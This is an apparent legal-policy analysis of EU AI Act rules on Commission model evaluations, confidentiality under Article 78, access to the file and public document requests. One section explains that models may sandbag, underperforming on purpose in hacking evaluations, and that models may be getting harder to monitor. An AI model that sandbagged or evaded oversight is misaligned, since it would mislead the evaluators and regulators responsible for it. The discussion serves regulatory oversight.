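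| Stop one expert from evaluating rival developers | Earlier evaluations count when the Commission assesses independence | Partly met |
| Bar direct appointments from the scientific panel | Direct appointments stay | Rejected |

Industry got more of what it wanted on the rules about experts than on access itself. In one respect, the final text is stricter on developers than the draft. The draft, as quoted by PPC Land (2026), listed "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the final text added the phrase "not limited to". The ban on impeding constraints also appears to be new. The draft required only timely and effective access, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

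AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticized the staff-level rule for a different reason, according to PPC Land. It argued that the standard would vary between developers because companies differ in what they let their employees see. It proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The adopted text keeps the staff-level rule but also requires that access be appropriate, which is close to what the association proposed.

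The Act partly supports CCIA Europe's argument that model access should be a last resort. It puts documents before model access when the Commission is checking compliance, but sets no such order for investigations of systemic risk. An implementing regulation could hardly add a condition that the Act left out. Article 92(2) also expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the scientific panel to evaluate models, so CCIA Europe's objection that the Act does not give the panel this task is weaker still.

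The objection to disabling logging is much stronger. CCIA Europe pointed out that Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to maintain adequate cybersecurity, which includes keeping logs. The Commission is unlikely to fine a company for following its order, but a data protection authority or financial regulator, which did not give the order, might be less lenient. The only change in the final text is that developers may have to "disable" logging, rather than "disable and remove" it as in the draft.

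CCIA Europe suggested using controlled evaluation environments instead, which are closed settings where logging continues but the test stays confidential. This seems workable, and the regulation does not prevent the Commission from agreeing to it.

### Why evaluators want more than an API

An evaluator with only API access sees a model's answers but not how the model produced them. This is a problem if a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, because the evaluator can't distinguish a model that deliberately underperforms on hacking tests from one that can't hack.

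Uuk's main example is METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

The example supports deeper access than METR had, but not necessarily access to weights. A developer could show evaluators the model's written reasoning through a special API without sharing the weights. The case for access to weights and system state depends on how far evaluators can trust that reasoning. If a model can solve hard problems without writing its steps down, evaluators have to look at what happens inside it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about signs that new models are becoming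 harder to monitor.

Uuk also wanted the regulation to state that the Commission can test versions of a model without safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and anyone who removes the refusals can use that capability. The adopted text does not mention such versions, but the staff-level rule probably covers them because developers' own safety teams commonly test them. CAISI already gets them from American developers by agreement, so a request from the Commission would not be unusual.

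Evaluators generally find more when they have more time, and Uuk asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk. The regulation sets no minimum period, so the Commission decides how long each evaluation lasts.

Deeper access to a model makes an evaluation more reliable, but it also means a leak would do more damage. Inspecting the weights on the developer's own machines would avoid much of this tradeoff.

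### No reported evaluation by December 2026

There are no reports that the AI Office has used Article 92. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic. An open letter summarized in Uuk's newsletter on November 24 urged EU leaders to follow up those requests with further steps, starting with evaluations, so its signatories evidently thought no evaluations had begun.

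The Commission may be getting closer to a compliance evaluation. By late November it had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how their safety practices had changed. If it finds the new answers insufficient too, it will have met the condition for an evaluation.

The EU has obtained access to some advanced models through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office. In September, ENISA began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's spokesman attributed the access to Mythos 5 to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not to a legal demand.

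That access came three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The Commission could not have used Article 92 for most of that time, because the powers it grants took effect only on August 2. A future delay would be a better test of whether the Commission is willing to use them.

An evaluation could also take place without the public knowing, because neither Article 92 nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to announce evaluations or publish the results. Uuk had asked for published summaries with trade secrets removed, but the adopted text does not require them. The spokesperson's statement makes a secret evaluation of OpenAI or Anthropic unlikely, but it did not cover other developers.

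## What Article 78 requires of those who receive the information

Article 78 of the AI Act is the secrecy rule for everyone who helps to apply the Act, from Commission officials to a consultant who joins a single model test. Paragraph 1 obliges them to keep what they learn confidential. Paragraph 2 limits what authorities may ask for, and requires them to protect the data and to delete it once they no longer need it. (Paragraphs 3 to 5 concern exchanges between authorities, warnings and foreign regulators.)

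Article 78 is short and relies heavily on other law. It requires people to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so many of the details come from the EU treaties, the Commission's staff rules and the commitments that outside experts make.

### When the duty began

Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025. The Act's default date is August 2, 2026, but Article 113 sets out exceptions, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* lists Article 78 among them. The header of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, a widely used copy of the text, gives the 2026 date. This is most likely a mistake, since the same site's *The AI Act* gives the 2025 date.

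The secrecy duty began a year before many of the Act's investigatory powers, according to the dates in DLA Piper (2025). It therefore covered the documents that developers gave the AI Office voluntarily during that year, in the informal compliance dialogues.

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 78. In the European Union's official text, the amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, also shows no change to Article 78. The article's start date is unchanged too, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

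### Who must keep what secret

Article 78(1) binds the Commission, which includes the AI Office. It also binds the national authorities that supervise AI products, the notified bodies that certify them, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". The last phrase is broad enough to cover an IT contractor who maintains the Office's servers or a translator who works on a developer's reply. It presumably does not cover a journalist who receives a leaked document, since the journalist has no part in applying the Act.

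The duty covers "information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks and activities", whether the developer sent it voluntarily or under a formal request. The wording doesn't require the information to come from the developer. If the AI Office tests a model and finds that it can break into a bank's network, the Office has plausibly "obtained" that result by carrying out its tasks, and must protect it like a document from the developer.

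Two other provisions of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) make clear that Article 78 covers the most important documents. Article 53(7) applies it to developers' technical files. Article 55(3) applies it to information from the extra duties on systemic-risk models, such as records of attacks on a model and reports of serious incidents. Both expressly include trade secrets.

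Neither provision mentions internal emails that the Commission requests under Article 91 or the early notification of a large training run under Article 52, but the general wording of Article 78(1) is broad enough to cover both.

### The five protected interests

People who hold the information must handle it in a way that protects, "in particular", five interests:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
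- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings;
- information that is classified under EU or national law.

Only the first interest belongs to developers. The list doesn't name model weights, but a closed model's weights easily qualify as a trade secret. A memo about a model's misbehaviour might not qualify, even if it would embarrass the developer. The second interest could still protect the memo during an investigation, but this would be for the Commission's benefit, and the protection might end with the investigation.

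The European Commission's official explanation, *Recital 167*, similarly describes the duty's purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among EU and national authorities. It lists trade secrets among the things to protect but does not mention the trust of the companies that own them.

### The exception for trade secrets

The first interest has an exception for "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943. That directive lets companies sue people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets. Under its Article 5, a court must dismiss the claim in four situations:

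- The defendant was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, which includes the freedom of the press.
- The defendant revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest.
- Workers told their representatives something that the representatives needed to know for their work.
- The defendant was protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognizes.

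If an AI Office official found that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result, the exception probably would not allow the official to give it to a newspaper. The exception qualifies only the first of the five interests, so the official would still have to protect the Commission's investigation. The staff rules also prohibit unauthorized disclosure and contain no matching exception for the press. If the developer sued, the newspaper would have a much better defence than the official.

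Officials have a narrower way to report wrongdoing. Under Articles 22a and 22b of the EU's Staff Regulations, they can tell their superiors or OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, about suspected illegal activity that harms the EU's interests. If they have given those bodies time to act, they can then go to the European Ombudsman or the president of the European Parliament, among others, but these articles don't provide for disclosure to the public.

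### Only what is strictly necessary

Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and for exercising their powers. The provisions that the Commission uses to get information are worded less strictly. Article 91 allows it to ask for additional information that is "necessary" to assess compliance, and the 2026 procedural regulation requires its access to a model to be "appropriate" to the evaluation.

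An implementing regulation cannot lower a standard in the Act it implements, so a developer can argue that a demand for weights must also pass the Act's stricter test. If the Commission could answer its question by sending prompts through an API and reading the model's written reasoning, it would not strictly need the weights. The Commission might reply that a request for access to a model isn't a request for "data", but that reply seems weak when it asks for a copy of the files.

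The "strictly necessary" limit may restrict requests less than its wording suggests. It refers to the risk of AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models, so the Office has to base requests to model developers mainly on the words about exercising its powers, which are broad. Developers can probably use the limit best in correspondence, to persuade the Office to accept a summary of 10,000 test logs before it insists on the logs themselves.

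### Security without a standard

Article 78 requires authorities to put in place "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". It doesn't name a technical standard or require an outside audit, and it has no special rule for model weights, which would be among the most valuable files the Commission could hold.

Some of the detail is in the Commission's internal rules. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Professional secrecy* page, on protecting business information, refers to Commission Decision 2017/46 on the security of the Commission's communication and information systems. Stricter rules apply to EU classified information, but a developer's trade secret isn't classified just because it is valuable.

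A flexible standard has some advantages, since a list of required security measures from 2024 would already be out of date. But it makes a breach of the duty harder to prove. If hackers got into the AI Office's document store, the developer would have to show that the Office's security measures had been inadequate, probably while knowing little about them.

Article 78 also doesn't oblige the Commission to tell a developer about a break-in. This seems a more serious omission than the missing standard. If thieves took a list of the employees with access to a developer's weights, and the developer learned of it within a day, it could change those employees' credentials.

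### What binds officials

EU officials had a duty of secrecy long before the AI Act. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU; consolidated version, European Union, 2016) forbids members of the EU's institutions, members of committees, officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty continues after a person leaves office. It also binds the commissioners, who are politicians rather than ordinary officials. The EU's legislators cannot remove this treaty duty by amending the AI Act.

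The consolidated Staff Regulations (European Union, 2025) have a broader rule. Article 17 bars officials from disclosing, without authorization, anything "received in the line of duty" unless it is already public. The rule applies without proof that the information was a trade secret, so it covers embarrassing memos as well as training methods. The duty continues after an official leaves. Article 19 requires officials to get permission before disclosing such information in legal proceedings, except before the EU's own court and disciplinary boards.

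The Staff Regulations also require former officials, for two years after leaving, to tell the institution about any new work they plan to take. If the work relates to what the official did in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. It has 30 working days to decide, and no reply within that time counts as consent.

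This gives the Commission a way to stop an official who has just read one developer's model report from joining a competitor. But the test concerns the institution's interests, and the developer has no formal say. Use of the information would also be hard to police, because someone who remembers a good training method may use it at a new employer without disclosing a document.

### What binds outside experts and the scientific panel

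The duties to secure and delete data in Article 78(2) apply only to "authorities", so they do not directly bind an outside expert evaluating a model in a university laboratory. The European Commission's procedural regulation extends Article 78(2) to appointed experts and requires them to comply with Article 339 TFEU, which would not otherwise clearly cover someone outside the EU's staff. Under their promise of confidentiality, they must also keep sensitive information intact and available to the Commission.

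*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets separate rules for the scientific panel. Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, which the panel's secretariat publishes. They must also comply with Article 339 TFEU and with the Commission's security rules for classified and sensitive unclassified information.

The panel is large. The European Commission says it has recruited 60 experts, which is the maximum, and up to a fifth of them may come from outside the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area. But membership doesn't give an expert free access to developers' documents. When the panel wants the Commission to request information from a developer, the procedure works as follows:

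1. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, explains why the panel needs the information. At least a third of the members must support the request, which means 20 when the panel is full.
2. The AI Office checks that the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
3. The members who will see the information declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose, and describe how they will protect it.
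4. The Office gives access through secure technical means to those members only. They are normally the rapporteur and two contributors.

The Office can refuse if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. This procedure is more careful than anything in Article 78, especially the promise about purpose. The panel's confidentiality article has no express duty to delete, which would matter if members could download files. If they can only read them on the Office's system, they should have little to delete.

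Sanctions against outsiders are weaker. The Commission can dismiss a panel member or end an evaluator's appointment, but a professor with a permanent post elsewhere might lose little income.

### How long the Commission may keep a file

The Commission must delete the data it collects once it is "no longer needed for the purpose for which it was obtained". The Act does not set a fixed retention period.

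The time limits for fines suggest how long the Commission might want to keep a file. Under its procedural regulation, the Commission can fine a developer within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, within five years of its end. Certain steps in an investigation restart the five-year period, including a request for documents or model access, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a case about the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

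An invented example shows how the limits work.

| Event | Date | The Commission can impose a fine until |
|---|---|---|
| The breach ends | September 2026 | September 2031 |
| The Commission requests documents | March 2030 | March 2035 |
| The Commission opens proceedings | February 2035 | September 2036 |

The last step would have moved the limit to February 2040, but the ten-year maximum prevents this.

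The Commission could argue that it needs the documents for as long as it can still impose a fine. It could add that a closed case may reopen, for example if the developer's answers turn out to have been misleading. That would be hard to prove if officials had deleted the answers.

Developers can reasonably reply that a limitation period restricts when the Commission may punish a company, and does not authorize it to keep the company's papers until the period expires. The duty to delete depends on the purpose of the particular request. If the Commission asked for a developer's security plan to check it, and found no problem, that purpose is fulfilled. The mere possibility that someone will want the plan in 2036 isn't a present need. If it were, the Commission would never have to delete anything before the period expired, and the words "as soon as" would mean very little.

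The sensible solution is probably to keep different materials for different lengths of time. The Commission could delete its copy of the weights when the evaluation ends and keep the test results and a record of how it obtained them. It could keep a developer's written answers for longer, because they may be evidence in a case about misleading information. Article 78 doesn't require the Commission to publish a retention schedule or to confirm a deletion to the developer. The duty to delete applies to "data collected", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers notes and reports that officials write themselves.

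Information in a supervisor's file can also lose its protection over time. In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor who had lost money to a fraudulent company sought documents about it from a financial supervisor. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential, and that information generally stops being confidential once it is at least five years old, as Agence Europe's *Content of supervision file is not necessarily confidential, says Court* reports. Older information can stay confidential if the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position.

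The ruling interpreted a directive on financial markets, so it does not decide how Article 78 works, but the same reasoning would suit AI quite well. A five-year-old list of computing costs is mostly out of date. An unpublished method of preparing training data might still be valuable, and the developer should be ready to explain why.

### Use inside the Commission

A duty to keep information from outsiders does not stop colleagues from using it. The AI Office is part of the directorate-general that also enforces the EU's law on online platforms, and some AI developers own very large platforms. Officials investigating a company's social network could be interested in a description of training data that the company supplied under the AI Act.

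Unlike some other EU laws, Article 78 has no sentence limiting the use of information to the purpose for which officials obtained it. Article 17 of the EU's merger rules, for example, as reproduced by Better Regulation, allows officials to use information "only for the purposes of the relevant request, investigation or hearing".

Under Article 75a(8), which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act, the AI Office may use what it collects under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act. But Article 75a concerns AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and not the model itself. So a developer may have clearer protection against the reuse of documents about its chatbot than of documents about the underlying model.

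The difference matters because, according to a Lexploria summary of an EU competition case, a ban on disclosure does not guarantee that officials will disregard information they learn. A developer could argue that Article 78 limits use indirectly, because each request must state its purpose and the Commission must delete the data when that purpose ends. The argument is reasonable, but an express limit on use would have been much safer.

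### What a developer can do after a leak

Article 78 sets no penalty of its own. The Act provides for fines on developers but not on a Commission department that loses a developer's secrets, so the developer has to rely on general EU law.

The main remedy is a claim for damages. Article 340 TFEU requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in the performance of their duties. The developer must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives it rights, an actual loss, and a direct link between the breach and the loss.

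Such claims can succeed. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the EU's court held the Commission liable to an informant whose former employer had identified him from documents the Commission handed over. The court relied on an earlier version of the duty in Article 339. It halved his damages because he was partly to blame.

A developer would probably find causation the hardest part to prove. Suppose a competitor starts using a similar training method six months after an evaluation. The competitor may have got the method from the Commission's file, hired one of the developer's engineers, or had the same idea. The developer might have been able to tell from its own logs, but the Commission had required it to switch off logging.

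The developer might not be able to prove a breach either. A theft by skilled hackers doesn't show that the Commission's security was inadequate. If an official sold a document, the EU might argue that the official was not performing their duties, and the developer would then have to base its claim on poor supervision or security.

The Commission can discipline the official responsible, with penalties from a written warning to dismissal. Under Article 22 of the Staff Regulations, an official who commits serious misconduct may have to pay for the damage, but the money goes to the EU. In 2016, 8 of the 75 cases registered by IDOC, the Commission's disciplinary office, concerned confidentiality rules, so such cases were a regular part of its work. The figure is old and doesn't show whether any case involved AI or how many of the eight officials were at fault.

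If the leak came from an outside expert, the developer could probably sue the expert in a national court under trade secrets law. This may be simpler than suing the EU, though few experts could pay for the loss of a valuable training method.

None of these remedies makes the information secret again, so a developer is much better off preventing disclosure. In proceedings that may end in a fine, the procedural regulation requires the Commission to warn a company before disclosing information the company has claimed is confidential. The company then has one week to object. If it does, the Commission can still adopt a reasoned decision to disclose the information, but not until at least a week after notifying the company.

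The company can use that second week to ask the EU's courts to suspend the decision. It has to request the suspension separately, because bringing a case does not by itself stop the disclosure. A week is little time to explain to a judge why a paragraph about training data should be protected, so a careful developer would prepare the explanation when it submits the document.

The warning applies only in formal proceedings, but it rests on an older principle. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), a competition case, the EU's court held that before the Commission passes on what a company says are business secrets, it must give the company the chance to go to court. A developer could also rely on this ruling before formal proceedings begin. Neither the warning nor the ruling protects against an unplanned leak.

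### Does secrecy obstruct oversight?

*Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, argues that Article 78 lets companies use trade secrets to obstruct regulators. Gauci, the Maltese lawyer who wrote it, says that "the mere assertion of confidentiality often suffices" to block or delay access, and that authorities must first go to court for the right to see relevant material.

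Part of the argument rests on words that are not in the law. Gauci quotes Article 78 as providing that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". The article contains no such phrase. The nearest thing to it is the second protected interest, the effective implementation of the Act. Gauci also writes that disclosure is allowed only where "strictly necessary", but in the Act those words limit what authorities may request. (Later in the post, Gauci quotes the limit correctly.)

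Article 78 governs what people do with information after they receive it. It does not give a developer a right to withhold anything that the Commission requests under Article 91. Article 53(7) regulates how the AI Office treats developers' trade secrets, so it would be pointless if developers could keep those secrets from the Office.

Gauci also relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not refuse to explain an automated credit score simply by claiming a trade secret, and that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. That case concerned a person's right to an explanation under data protection law. If anything, it supports the idea behind Article 78 that a regulator may see a secret that the public may not.

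Some of the criticism is still valid. A company can label almost everything confidential and make officials argue over each page, and its lawyers can dispute what is "strictly necessary". Gauci proposed that companies should have to justify their claims within 30 days. A year later, the procedural regulation adopted a version of this for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to substantiate its claims document by document, and can treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so. No equivalent rule applies before proceedings open, but the Commission already has the documents at that stage, so an exaggerated claim mostly affects who else can see them.

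The more convincing worry is that the AI Office itself may escape oversight. If it reads a troubling safety report and does nothing, outsiders may never learn that it had the report.

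## When confidential information can leave the AI Office

Confidential information can lawfully leave the AI Office in several ways, despite the secrecy duty. A company facing a fine can see the evidence against it, which may include a competitor's documents. Members of the public can request documents under the EU's public-records law. The Commission can also share information with national authorities and foreign regulators, and use it to issue warnings.

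### When a competitor faces a fine

A company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence the European Commission holds, which is called access to the file. This right comes from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also requires respect for business secrets. Articles 8 and 9 of the Commission's procedural regulation set out the details. The right begins when the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened proceedings against any developer, so these rules are untested.

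Only the accused company has the right to read the file, which prevents companies from filing complaints just to see a rival's secrets. A customer whose complaint started the case can still comment before the Commission closes it.

Suppose the Commission accuses Alder, an invented developer, of failing to contain a model during a test, and its preliminary findings cite a memo from Birch, a rival, on how Birch isolates its models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from a developer to check that developer's compliance, but does not mention demanding evidence about a competitor. So Birch probably volunteered the memo or supplied it during a check on Birch itself.

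The Commission must tell Birch that others may get access to the memo. Besides justifying its claims of confidentiality, Birch may have to mark the secret passages, provide a redacted copy and describe each redaction without revealing the secret. "Name of the software that monitors network traffic" would be a useful description, but Alder would learn almost nothing from "confidential technical information".

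The Commission may disagree with a redaction because it thinks the passage isn't secret, or because it accepts that the passage is secret but finds an overriding interest in disclosing it. According to the regulation's introduction, the Commission should weigh Alder's need for each document against the harm to Birch. Alder could therefore receive a genuine trade secret if it needed the information to defend itself.

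Once the Commission announces that it intends to disclose a passage, Birch has the usual week to object and, after a reasoned decision, at least another week to go to court. The regulation sets no minimum time for the Commission to decide, so objecting on the first day could lead to earlier disclosure. Birch therefore has little reason to reply before the first week is nearly over.

### What the accused company's advisers can read

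Birch's redactions mainly affect what Alder's own staff can see. Alder's outside advisers normally get the complete text.

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Alder's staff | Redacted copies of the documents that the preliminary findings mention |
| Alder's named outside advisers | Normally every document on the file, without redactions |

Neither group has a right to see the internal documents or correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. But the Commission can disclose and use any information it needs to prove the breach.

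The advisers can be lawyers, economists or technical experts. Alder must give their names to the Commission in advance, and none of them may be an Alder employee when the Commission sets the terms of access. They can't share what they read with anyone who has not signed those terms, including Alder's engineers. They may use it only in this case or in related proceedings about the AI Act. The Commission decides how long they have access and whether they read the documents online or at its offices. Its offices would be the safer choice for source code.

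Birch has less control over this kind of access. Article 8 does not expressly give it a week to object before the advisers see the full memo. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or partly redact a document if the likely harm to Birch outweighs the document's importance to Alder's defence. Birch would be wise to make that argument when it submits the memo, because it may not get another chance.

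The regulation also does not require the Commission to tell Birch who the advisers are. An outside lawyer could work for Alder on this case and for another competitor of Birch on something else. An adviser who later reports a move to Alder or one of its competitors must confirm that they no longer have access to the documents, but could still remember a training method. Article 8 sets no penalty for breaking the terms, so Birch might have to sue the adviser under trade secrets law.

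The system is also inconvenient for Alder, because its advisers may find a passage that helps its defence but need an Alder engineer to explain it. Within one week of getting access, they can request a non-confidential version for Alder or ask for another outside adviser to be given access. The Commission can agree only in exceptional cases, where the extra access is indispensable to Alder's right to be heard. It must first ask Birch to agree, but can decide for itself if Birch refuses.

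The Commission can give access to redacted copies instead if giving outside advisers the whole file would cause disproportionate delay or work. For a small case with 50 documents, redaction might be simpler for everyone.

### Documents that a company volunteers

Under Article 9(2), companies that voluntarily supply documents agree that the Commission may give access to them under Article 8. The effect of this agreement is probably modest. Birch would be agreeing to Article 8 as a whole, including its redactions and restrictions on advisers, and could still mark its secrets and object to their disclosure. The Commission can also give access under Article 8 to documents it obtained by compulsion, so refusing to volunteer a memo would not protect the memo if the Commission later demanded it.

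Birch's main loss is the argument that it supplied the memo on the understanding that no competitor would ever see it. An official's reassurance in an informal meeting would therefore be a weak basis for sharing a valuable secret. Because Birch is volunteering the memo, however, it can leave out the most sensitive details.

The rule may not cover everything that developers have volunteered. It refers to documents that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under the regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly volunteered documents about the summer's incidents before any proceedings opened, so on a literal reading they have not agreed to anything under Article 9(2). The Commission could reply that older documents become part of the file when proceedings open. I think the literal reading is slightly better, but it might not help the companies much, because Article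 8 gives access to "all documents" on the file whether or not their owners agreed.

### Is access to the file too broad?

CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the trade association's response to the draft regulation, called this access "overly broad and disproportionate". It warned that documents cited in preliminary findings could contain source code and other highly sensitive secrets. It argued for limiting access to people who need to know, and objected to the Commission's wide discretion over redactions.

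But the accused company must be able to defend itself. The Commission chooses which documents to cite, and may overlook or leave out some that help the company. If Birch's memo said that even careful developers occasionally fail to contain a model, Alder would want to use that sentence. But Alder can't explain why it needs a document it doesn't know exists. Letting outside advisers read the whole file solves this problem without showing Birch's secrets to Alder's engineers.

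Developers would also want these rights for themselves. The same submission argued for stronger rights of defence, including more time to answer preliminary findings. A developer whose documents are in a competitor's file this year may face a fine next year and want to read that competitor's documents. For these reasons, I think the case for broad access is stronger than CCIA Europe's objection, provided the advisers respect the terms.

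CCIA Europe's complaint about deadlines is more convincing. The group said one week is too short to object to disclosure, especially if a company disputes many passages, and asked for extensions in large or complex cases. The final regulation kept the one-week limit. Article 13 allows the Commission to extend deadlines it sets itself, but the regulation sets this one, so that power may not apply here. The Commission could still help by sending its notices in batches.

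CCIA Europe did get a partial concession on the time for answering preliminary findings. It asked for at least four weeks, and the final text raised the minimum from the draft's 14 days to 21. A company's answer still can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes.

### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, request documents that the Commission holds. They don't have to give a reason. An American developer without an EU office has no such right, but its lawyer in Brussels could make the request. These requests put secrets at greater risk than access to the file does, because applicants don't sign terms of disclosure and can generally share the documents they receive.

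The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A similar exception protects the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. The exception for public security applies even if there is a public interest in disclosure, and it could cover a test report that explains how to get a model to help with a biological weapon.

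Normally, officials have to assess each document and release any parts that no exception covers. If they are unsure about a company's document, they consult the company. The company can explain which passages would harm it if released, but it has no veto. If the Commission decides to release them anyway, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The European Commission's *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026) reports that 28.5% of initial decisions on requested documents gave full access, 48.7% gave partial access and 22.8% refused access. More than half of the exceptions applied at this stage concerned personal data, and 13.9% concerned commercial interests. The directorate-general that contains the AI Office received about 360 of the 6,434 initial applications (5.6%), but most of its work has nothing to do with AI models. The average success rate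 is therefore a poor guide to whether a request for a developer's model report would succeed.

### The presumption that investigation files stay closed

The EU's courts allow the Commission to refuse access to some kinds of files on a general presumption that disclosure would cause harm, without assessing each document. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* cites two leading judgments, *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* on state aid and *Agrofert* on mergers.

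In a case about online platforms, the Commission named four conditions for a presumption, which the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the refusal by the European Commission to give public access* summarizes. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. Here is how the conditions might apply to an AI developer's documents:

| Condition | Documents in a case that may end in a fine | A routine model report |
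|---|---|---|
| The documents belong to the same set | Yes, the case file | Less clear |
| Special rules govern access to them | Yes, Articles 8 and 9 | Not before preliminary findings |
| They relate to a procedure that needs protection | Yes | Arguable |
| Companies must submit sensitive information | Yes, under Article 91 | Partly, since developers send these reports under a voluntary code |

A court would probably accept the presumption for the file in a formal case. The presumption is harder to justify for a report that a developer sends during routine supervision, but the Commission could still withhold the sensitive parts after reading it.

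The Commission's own rules go further by listing types of documents that it presumes it should not release (European Commission, 2024). The list includes files under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large digital companies. It doesn't name the AI Act but adds "comparable administrative procedures", which could easily include an investigation of an AI developer. Applicants can get such documents only by showing an overriding public interest.

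Privacy International, a campaign group, objects that no court had established a presumption for either of the two digital laws when the Commission adopted the list. It quotes an internal briefing note that described the list as codifying existing case law. ClientEarth, an environmental law organization, challenged the rules in court in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025). The list shows how the Commission is likely to answer a request for an AI developer's file. But the Commission cannot change Regulation 1049/2001 through its internal rules, and the courts would make the final decision.

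### Two complaints about online platforms

The Ombudsman has considered the presumption in two cases under the Digital Services Act, with different results.

In the first, someone requested the Commission's correspondence with Romanian authorities about the country's annulled 2024 presidential election. The Commission refused to release the correspondence, which was part of two open investigations. In December 2025, the European Ombudsman noted that no EU court had recognized a presumption for this kind of investigation. But after her staff inspected the documents, she found the refusal reasonable, because disclosure would have harmed the investigations and the commercial interests of TikTok's parent company.

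The second case is closer to what AI developers have to worry about. In September 2023, the social network X sent the Commission a report on the risks of its service, and a journalist requested it two weeks later. The Commission refused, opened an investigation of X in December, and then relied on the presumption when it confirmed the refusal. In May 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found this to be maladministration, because the Commission should have examined the report itself and considered releasing parts of it, including passages that X had redacted from its published version. The Commission did not accept her recommendation to do so.

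The AI equivalent of X's report is the model report that a developer sends under the Code of Practice. If a journalist requested one and the Commission then opened an investigation, the dispute could look very similar. But the Commission has a better argument for keeping model reports confidential, because the AI Act does not require developers to publish them. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their risk reports with sensitive information removed, so X could not expect its whole report to stay secret.

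Some of the Ombudsman's reasoning would still help the journalist. The Commission had argued that X might not answer a consultation, which would force officials to decide for themselves what was sensitive. The Ombudsman replied that officials must always make their own assessment, even when a company answers. She added that if the Commission were right, no document written by an outsider could ever be released. The same reasoning applies to documents written by AI developers.

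The Commission can reveal information even when it refuses access to documents. As the Ombudsman noted in the Romanian case, it must normally give applicants a list of the documents it has identified, unless the list itself would reveal protected information. A claimant's lawyer might learn from such a list that a developer had reported an incident in March, and then ask a court to order the developer to produce its own copy of the report.

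### What counts as an overriding public interest

A request for information about the risks of AI would probably need more than a general argument for transparency. In *Batchelor v Commission* (*Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)*, 2026), a lawyer who had represented TikTok's owner, ByteDance, requested internal Commission documents about the company. The Commission found 15 documents and refused to release any. The EU General Court upheld the refusal in February 2026.

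The court required applicants to identify a public interest that could outweigh the reason for secrecy and to show precisely how releasing the particular documents would serve it. The court treated other companies' wish to understand the Commission's reasoning as a private interest. It also gave less weight to transparency in a case about one company than in lawmaking.

A journalist who requested a model report on the grounds that AI may be dangerous would probably fail this test. A patients' group would have a better argument if it could show that hospitals were using a model with a known flaw and that the report identified which versions to avoid. The Commission might respond that it could warn the hospitals without releasing the report.

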